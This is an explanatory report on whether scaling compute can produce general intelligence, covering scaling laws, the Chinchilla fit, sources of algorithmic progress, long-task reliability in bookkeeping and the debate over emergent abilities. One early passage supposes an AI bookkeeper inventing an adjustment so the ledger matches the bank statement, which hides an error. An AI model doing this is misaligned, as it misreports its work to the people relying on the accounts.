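# Whether scale alone can produce general intelligence, and how long-task stability differs from single-step skill

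## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Whether scale alone can produce general intelligence is a disputed question in artificial intelligence. *Scale* means the amount of computing power, data and parameters used to build or run a model, and *scale alone* means increasing these without a new kind of method. The dispute mostly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In under a decade, these models went from writing passable paragraphs to finishing work that takes a skilled person days. People who agree on this still disagree about whether today's models are a new kind of system or the same kind built with more resources. Much of that disagreement is about whether recent models have gained new abilities or mostly make fewer mistakes during long tasks.

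### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. It handles text in *tokens*, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", which narrows down the next word a good deal without determining it. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, fairly high for "table" and close to zero for "therefore". Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Models produce all their text this way, which matters a great deal for long tasks because everything a model has already written, including its mistakes, becomes part of its next input.

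The probabilities come from *parameters*, the numbers that the model's arithmetic uses to turn input text into a prediction. They start out random. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's average error in these predictions is its *loss*, and lower is better. Developers measure loss on text held back from training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. That is a large part of why developers could train on much of the internet and why, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note, parameter counts could climb into the trillions.

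*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of training text roughly doubles it. The term "scaling hypothesis" is used for two claims. The weak claim is that loss falls predictably as compute rises. The strong claim, the only one about something a user would notice, is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls.

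### From predicting text to doing work

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the internet. Developers make the model useful with further training. The kind that matters most here is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

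Reinforcement learning is limited by how quickly results can be scored. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation is correct thousands of times an hour, but nobody can check that fast whether a research direction is good. Researchers call a task *verifiable* if a program can check its result quickly. The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where such checks exist. The article covers measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

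A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps are ordinary tokens that the model reads back, so it can use partial results instead of producing the whole answer at once. This takes more computation per answer, which is why the definition of scale above covers running a model as well as building one.

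An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, gives the model a list of tools, carries out any tool request in the model's output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool request.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of accounting work that used two scaffolds. The plain one offered 91 tools for things like reading files, editing spreadsheets, running code and posting to accounting software. It allowed at most 500 steps and 5 million tokens per task, and showed the model how much of each remained. The more elaborate one blocked repeated identical requests and let the model pass narrower jobs to *subagents*, separate loops running alongside the main one. It raised scores by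 only 1.2 percentage points on average, so in accounting, at least, both success and failure depend mostly on the model.

All these layers make "scale alone" ambiguous. Pretraining is the clearest case, because it applies the same method with more of everything. Reinforcement learning is arguably either a different method or just another way to use more computing power. People who count it as a new method can say that scale alone has already failed, since no company built its current agents by pretraining only, while people who count it as more computing can say that the same systems show scale alone is working. Some of the disagreement is only about this definition, so it helps to ask which layers people mean when they defend or attack the claim.

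### One entry and a whole ledger

*Single-step skill* is how well a model does one self-contained task when asked once. Suppose a model keeps the books for a small shop. Given one invoice for 240 dollars of printer paper, it would almost always post the amount to office supplies under the right date.

*Long-task stability* is how well a model keeps up its accuracy, and repairs its errors, over many steps that depend on one another. If a model keeps a company's books for a year and records a supplier's refund as a payment in March, the March closing balance will be wrong. April opens with that balance, so its balances will be wrong too, even if the model posts every April entry correctly. When the ledger and the bank statement disagree in June, a good bookkeeper goes back and finds the refund. The model may instead invent an adjustment that makes the totals agree, which leaves two errors in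 the ledger.

One mistake does so much damage because later steps depend on it. If the shop had only wanted a thousand unrelated invoices sorted into folders, one mistake would have put one invoice in the wrong folder. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves 10 wrong, that any of the 10 could be critical, and that most accounting work needs totals to match exactly.

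Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a case similar to the invented shop. Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, gave the leading models of 2025 a year of financial records from a real software company. After the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded a transaction before they fully understood the source data, then struggled to correct it, and eventually gave up.

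A real company's books mix several kinds of difficulty, though. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) and execution (carrying the steps out). To isolate execution, they gave the models the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a list of common words with a number beside each one. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

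All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. These models had to answer directly, without intermediate reasoning, and reasoning models lasted far longer. Still, a model that looks up and adds numbers correctly on the first turn is unlikely to fail later because it doesn't know how to do either.

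Real bookkeeping is messier, and results there cast some doubt on the endurance explanation. Models have long been able to pass accounting exams. Benchek and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4, shown ten worked examples, averaged 85.1% across four accounting certifications. Their own test, from July 2026, consists of 160 tasks typical of a bookkeeper's month. The best of nine models met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Given eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, or more than 2.6% right all eight times.

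Benchek and colleagues sorted the failures of the three best models by cause, and reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of them, depending on the model. This suggests that the gap between 21.5% and 2.6% has more to do with missing skill than with unsteadiness, although the gap alone looks like unsteadiness.

A model that fails a long task eight times out of eight may lack the skill, or the task may have so many steps that at least one error is nearly certain on every attempt. Similarly, a model that makes an "error of reasoning" in the middle of a long task may avoid that error nine times in ten when given the same problem alone. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to test the steps separately and then together. Sinha and colleagues did this with running totals, but almost nobody does it with real work.

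### What "looks like general intelligence" means

General intelligence has many definitions, and most of them lead to disputes about minds. This report uses a deliberately shallow one, in which behaviour looks like general intelligence if, judged from outside, it succeeds across many unlike tasks. Meeting this definition doesn't imply inner understanding or experience. The tasks must differ in kind, so a chess program doesn't qualify by winning a million games of chess.

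By late 2026, AI had succeeded at many different kinds of tasks. Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI the same month, unsettled many in the industry (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). METR's newest measurements show leading models finishing tasks that take a human expert about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Yet OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). And Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at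 real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

Judging intelligence from outside avoids the question about minds, but leaves the hard question of what tests measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that researchers have no good theory of what an AI system's abilities are, and so cannot be confident that a given test measures the ability it is named after. People who pass the accountancy exams can usually keep a ledger, but language models showed a gap between the two that would be bizarre in a human accountant. A high score on a short test is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, and an outside judge has to look at many tasks, including long ones, before calling a model's intelligence general.

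### Kind or degree, skill or endurance

The kind-or-degree question is whether the progress from early language models to current agents is a change in kind or only more of what the earlier models already had. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as one between a change in kind and "a change in budget", and they suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle it. That seems right for the curves alone, because scores can rise either when a new ability appears or when an old one improves.

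The endurance question, which is narrower and easier to test, is whether recent gains come from new abilities or from holding steady over longer tasks. Much of its current form comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which proposed measuring models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Models at the time completed almost all tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than one in ten that took more than about four hours. To METR, agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than doing single steps. The figures alone don't establish this, because a four-hour task is usually harder as well as longer, and may contain a step that no four-minute task contains.

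To see how the narrow question bears on the broad one, suppose two models keep the shop's books. One makes a mistake about every fifty entries, the other about every fifty thousand. You probably couldn't tell them apart by watching each post a single invoice. But over a year, the shopkeeper could give the second model the whole job and couldn't trust the first with any of it. That difference looks dramatic from outside, even though the better model has no ability the worse one lacks. If long tasks in general are short skills repeated reliably, then much of what looks like a change in kind over a long task may be a change in degree.

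The inference has limits. Even if endurance explains most of the recent gains, that would not show that scale alone is enough, because the endurance might have come more from reinforcement learning or better scaffolds than from bigger models. And if long tasks require new skills, those skills could still have developed gradually, which would again be a change of degree.

The idea of endurance also has a problem, because long-task stability, as defined above, includes repairing errors as well as avoiding them. If a model becomes steadier just by making fewer errors, the argument of the previous paragraphs holds. But it could also become steadier by noticing in June that something went wrong in March and going back to find the refund. No single entry requires that, and it is far from obvious whether to count it as endurance or as a new skill.

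## How more computing power lowers prediction error

When developers put more computing power into pretraining, they can count only on a lower loss. Researchers have had formulas for predicting loss since 2020, but nobody has a formula for predicting whether the model also gets better at bookkeeping. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that engineers use the loss formulas to test designs on small models and to choose the size of a large model before paying for it.

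### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss, the measure of prediction error, fell along a *power law*, which means that multiplying the number of parameters or the amount of text by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Given plenty of text, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

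A model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N as L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant. The exponent for compute is smaller, about 0.05, even if the developer picks the best model size for each amount of compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the number of parameters held fixed, changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. Much of the appeal of "scale alone" came from results like this, which suggested that clever design mattered little compared with the amount of computing power.

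"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using additional compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. The big models of the next two years fit that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

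Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that, under their own advice, the amount of training text would grow so slowly that at around a trillion parameters the compute formula would predict a lower loss than that much text could support. They expected the laws to break down by that point, perhaps because models would have extracted all the reliable information in text. But this prediction depended on the slow growth of training text, and that part of the advice was wrong.

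### Dividing a budget between size and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a hundred times more computing power, a model should have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the text.

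Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the training schedule. A learning algorithm makes large adjustments early in a run and smaller ones later, and the final loss is lowest when this slowdown matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, which overstated the loss that a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Kaplan and colleagues also used mostly very small models.

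To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. They also fitted a single formula to their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence that begins "The cat jumped on the" could continue with "table" or "sofa". A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both shrink towards zero as the model and the training text grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

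Those constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team had averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up, and the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding the exponents for publication added further error.

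The mistake mattered because the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues tried. The advice seems robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately alters the inputs to the fit and finds that the advice still holds.

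With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses, rounded to three decimals:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total, including the floor of 1.817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size, same text | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
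| Ten times Chinchilla's size and text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from too little training text. Multiplying Chinchilla's parameter count and training text by ten each takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.886, or about 4%. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than half as much. No amount of compute could lower it by another 0.088, because that would put it below the floor.

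The 4% drop in loss removes more than half of the avoidable error, because Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above the floor and the larger model's is 0.069. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that distance from the floor is the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might greatly improve quality. But nobody knows the floor very precisely. Correcting the fit moved it by 0.12, about four fifths of Chinchilla's distance from it.

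All five rows also lie beyond the 16 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit. Formulas that agree on the fitted data can disagree far outside it. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on the same training runs. The two had similar errors in far extrapolation when fitted to the full set, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when they were fitted to a restricted set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such laws as local empirical models because the slope differs between experimental settings.

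### From loss to ability

The formula predicts only loss. A model's loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and the published figure is the average over all tokens. If one token in ten thousand is the last digit of a sum the model can't do, and the model gives each of the ten digits an equal chance, its loss on those tokens is about 2.3. If the next model does every sum perfectly, the average loss falls by 0.00023, which is too little to notice on a chart.

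Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point with an analogy to the economy, whose smooth growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. A model that predicts text better can also be worse at some tasks. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and beat it in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Training after pretraining can change abilities a great deal without affecting pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning.

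Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate the weak scaling hypothesis from the strong one because of this gap between loss and ability. To test the weak one, researchers only need to measure loss over a wide range of compute and check whether it keeps falling as a power law.

The test is a little less clean in practice, because a formula with a floor implies that the curve will eventually flatten. A flat stretch could therefore mean either that the law has failed or that the model is close to the floor. The test also has to allow for some variation in the exponents, since the general shape of the curve has held up better than any particular number. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin expect exponents between 0.1 and 0.35, but all three that Kaplan and colleagues found, for parameters, text and compute, are below 0.1.

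The strong hypothesis, that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls, rests on an argument about compression. A model cannot have memorised text it has never seen, so it has to learn the regularities behind such text to predict it well. According to the argument, the most compact summary of those regularities is a working model of whatever produced the text. As some support for this, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a finding that a language model playing the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, and that this representation affected its moves.

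They object to the word "unexpectedly" because it makes the hypothesis impossible to refute. If a larger model shows a new ability, that counts as a success, and if it doesn't, the ability may still appear in the next one. For a fair test, researchers would need to state in advance which ability should appear at which scale. They would also need to score the results in several ways, since the choice of score can make progress look sudden. The test itself would have to be valid for machines, which IQ tests are not.

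We can now test a more modest claim, that scores rise predictably with compute, whether or not any ability appears suddenly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested it on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. After adjustment for developer and release period, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. This is decent evidence that more compute improves exam performance, but not much evidence about performance on long tasks, such as a year of bookkeeping.

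### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Scale cannot explain why the same ability keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could reach 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

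This is the price of running a model, though, and it falls as chips get cheaper and competition cuts into profits, not just as methods improve. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because its maker can briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove these effects and estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year overall, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

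At the frontier, where developers try to beat the best existing score, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. The compute used for the best model in their data grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Better methods contributed much more below the frontier, where the compute major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

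This is probably the best statistical case for scale, but it stops in March 2025 and relies mainly on one exam. It also counts compute as parameters times training tokens, which leaves out most of the compute that reinforcement learning adds.

The split also assumes that compute and methods contribute separately, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

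Most of the rest, they argue, came from two changes that help more at larger scale. One was switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's. The other, much bigger, was switching from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, to the Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that, at 2023 compute budgets, the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

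If that is right, the 5,000-fold growth in compute helped so much partly because developers used it to train Transformers. Nearly every model from those years was a Transformer, so a statistical comparison among them counts the architecture's contribution as an effect of compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the finding extrapolates from experiments that stop at around 10^18 operations to conclusions about 10^23. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of the same finding, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. With flat budgets, they might have looked for and found methods that work well at small scale.

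Better text is a third candidate, and it is easy to confuse with scale, which here includes using more tokens but not choosing better ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times.

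If those factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for combined progress in methods and data, including training after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so part of the gap may come from the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The rest may be uncertainty, because the published estimates differ widely and are based on little data.

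Over the last several years, developers changed the model design, the training text and how they divided the compute budget, so "scale alone" doesn't describe that period if it means the same method with more of everything. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that growing compute was necessary for new records and made several of the best ideas effective.

### Larger runs and the supply of text

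Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether bigger pretraining runs were still lowering loss, because the leading companies rarely published their results. In November 2026 OpenAI released losses for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It measured them after pretraining, using held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

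Raschka (2026) cites the figures as support for the claim in the title of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In December, Anthropic published its own falling curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study.

The curves are strong evidence against a plateau but weaker evidence for the power law, because they plot loss against time rather than compute. A sudden drop could come from larger runs, better methods or training text that more closely resembles the test. The slow years may partly reflect how OpenAI chose to use its resources. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the company used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model.

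Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports losses for four training runs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The runs used the same recipe, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before. On private code, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by less than half as much as the previous one, and the gains also shrank on research papers and mathematics problems. Four runs are too few to show whether the loss is approaching a floor or one run was disappointing.

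The same runs are also evidence that better methods help. The third run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

Text may be harder to obtain than compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a trillion-parameter model needs about 21 trillion tokens to use its compute budget well, and a ten-trillion-parameter model needs about 216 trillion. Making a model larger can't make up for a lack of text. In the corrected formula, a model of unlimited size trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens still has a loss of 1.892. The 700-billion-parameter model in the table, trained on ten times as much text, has a lower loss. Critics of scaling think the supply of text sets a firm limit, because people have written only so much that is worth training on.

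The usual reply is that developers can improve text as well as collect it. Epoch AI describes a move from raw web pages towards heavily filtered text and *synthetic data*, which is text written by models. It also describes *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation explains how developers can approximate existing models with little compute better than it explains new records, because someone must first train the teacher. But filtering needs no teacher, and Patel and Han's twelvefold gain suggests that models can now learn considerably more from a fixed number of tokens.

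The Chinchilla formula does little to settle this. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained on the same text twice, and D in their formula counts tokens regardless of quality. The loss of 1.892 is therefore a limit for 1.4 trillion tokens of the text they had in 2022, and a better collection of the same size could well have a lower limit.

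## Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually as models grow

Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, but scores on particular tasks don't always improve smoothly. On some tests, small models and models ten times larger both do no better than chance, but a still larger one does well. People who believe that scaling has produced a change in kind usually cite these jumps.

### The case for a change in kind

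*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an *emergent ability*. It is an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

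Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the model grew, and even the version with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the design, in which the model reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right, and the version with 540 billion parameters beat chance, so more scale was enough without the change in design.

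Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, which reasoning models are now trained to do, helped with math word problems only from around 100 billion parameters. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

The model size at which an ability appears can vary for the same task. Wei and colleagues point to 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA did little better than chance with well over 100 billion parameters, but PaLM succeeded with 62 billion, perhaps because its training text was better. The definition of emergence is also very broad. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that children speak only after years of effort, so by the same standard every human ability would be emergent. Calling an ability emergent is interesting only if the change is sharp or hard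 to predict, and both depend partly on how researchers measure the ability.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers chose to score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

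| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

The loss column is minus the natural logarithm of p. If the loss on these tokens falls smoothly as models grow, the average number of wrong tokens falls smoothly too, but the chance of a perfect answer can rise sharply. A model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy per token makes one-fifth as many errors, and its chance of getting all ten tokens right rises from about 0.1% to 35%. Anyone who sees only that score will think the ability has just appeared. The probabilities multiply in the same way when the ten items are steps in a task instead of tokens in an answer.

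Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% accuracy per token gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Large gaps between model sizes also exaggerate it. Schaeffer and colleagues could use only four GPT-3 models, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Gradual improvement across that 26-fold gap looks like a sudden jump.

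To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, scores jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, scores improved smoothly. With many more questions, they found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts.

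"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the reported jumps. In a list of jumps that Wei had annotated by hand, only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules had produced any, and two of those four accounted for over 92% of the jumps. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. This threshold distorts the results because, on a question with two options, a model can go from zero to full marks when the probability it assigns to the right option rises from 49% to 51%.

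Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in the measured ability of image models. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such jumps in these models before, and their image classifiers improved smoothly with size. An "emergent ability" appeared when they counted a model as successful only if it labelled every image in a group correctly.

A sudden rise in a score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in a model. Sudden changes may still happen, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim otherwise. Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this effect on six BIG-Bench tasks, where small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this didn't explain the jumps in the scores or let anyone predict where they would occur.

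Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) raise a practical objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. The all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, as with the totals in a ledger. A model can therefore become useful quite suddenly even if the underlying skill grew steadily.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

Some of this dispute arises because calling an ability "qualitatively new" can mean that it was unpredictable, that it appears discontinuously on every reasonable scale of measurement, or that a different internal mechanism produces it.

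An ability can be new in one of these ways and not in the others. Water freezes abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. A firm that moves its accounts from paper to software one at a time changes its bookkeeping mechanism without any sudden break. Evidence for one meaning therefore doesn't automatically support another, and the argument about scoring mostly concerns discontinuity.

### Unpredictable in advance

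How predictable an ability is depends on the forecaster's methods as well as on the ability itself. In 2022, researchers who wanted to forecast a larger model's score from smaller models had only near-zero scores to work with, and those showed no trend.

Snell and colleagues found one way to get a trend. *Fine-tuning* is a short period of extra training on a particular task, and they noticed that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, and so with less pretraining, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning examples a model gets, the earlier this happens. They fitted the relationship with the formula

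E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when ordinary models would begin to succeed, they reduced D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

They fitted the formula using saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, they could predict results for models with about four times the compute, but on the other two tests only about twice. They admit this is far short of the thousandfold range over which OpenAI had forecast scores that were already rising.

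Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, went much further by changing only the test. They gave each model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole solution with some words blanked out. In a third version, they combined the model's predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. The pretrained models they studied scored almost nothing on ordinary GSM8K until about 10^22 operations of training compute. With half the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

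More help turned out to act much like a larger model. That let them fit accuracy with a single S-shaped function of

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help and the βs are fitted constants. Further constants set the floor and the ceiling of the curve. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the ordinary test. From models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as much. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary forecast came out 12 points too low even when it used models with up to a tenth of the large model's compute.

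This is strong evidence against the claim that such jumps are inherently unpredictable. But the method needs worked solutions, so somebody must already know how to do the task, and the thousandfold forecast also needed the stronger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues also excluded from their main results any combination of test and model family in which every model scored zero, so those results are little help in estimating how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

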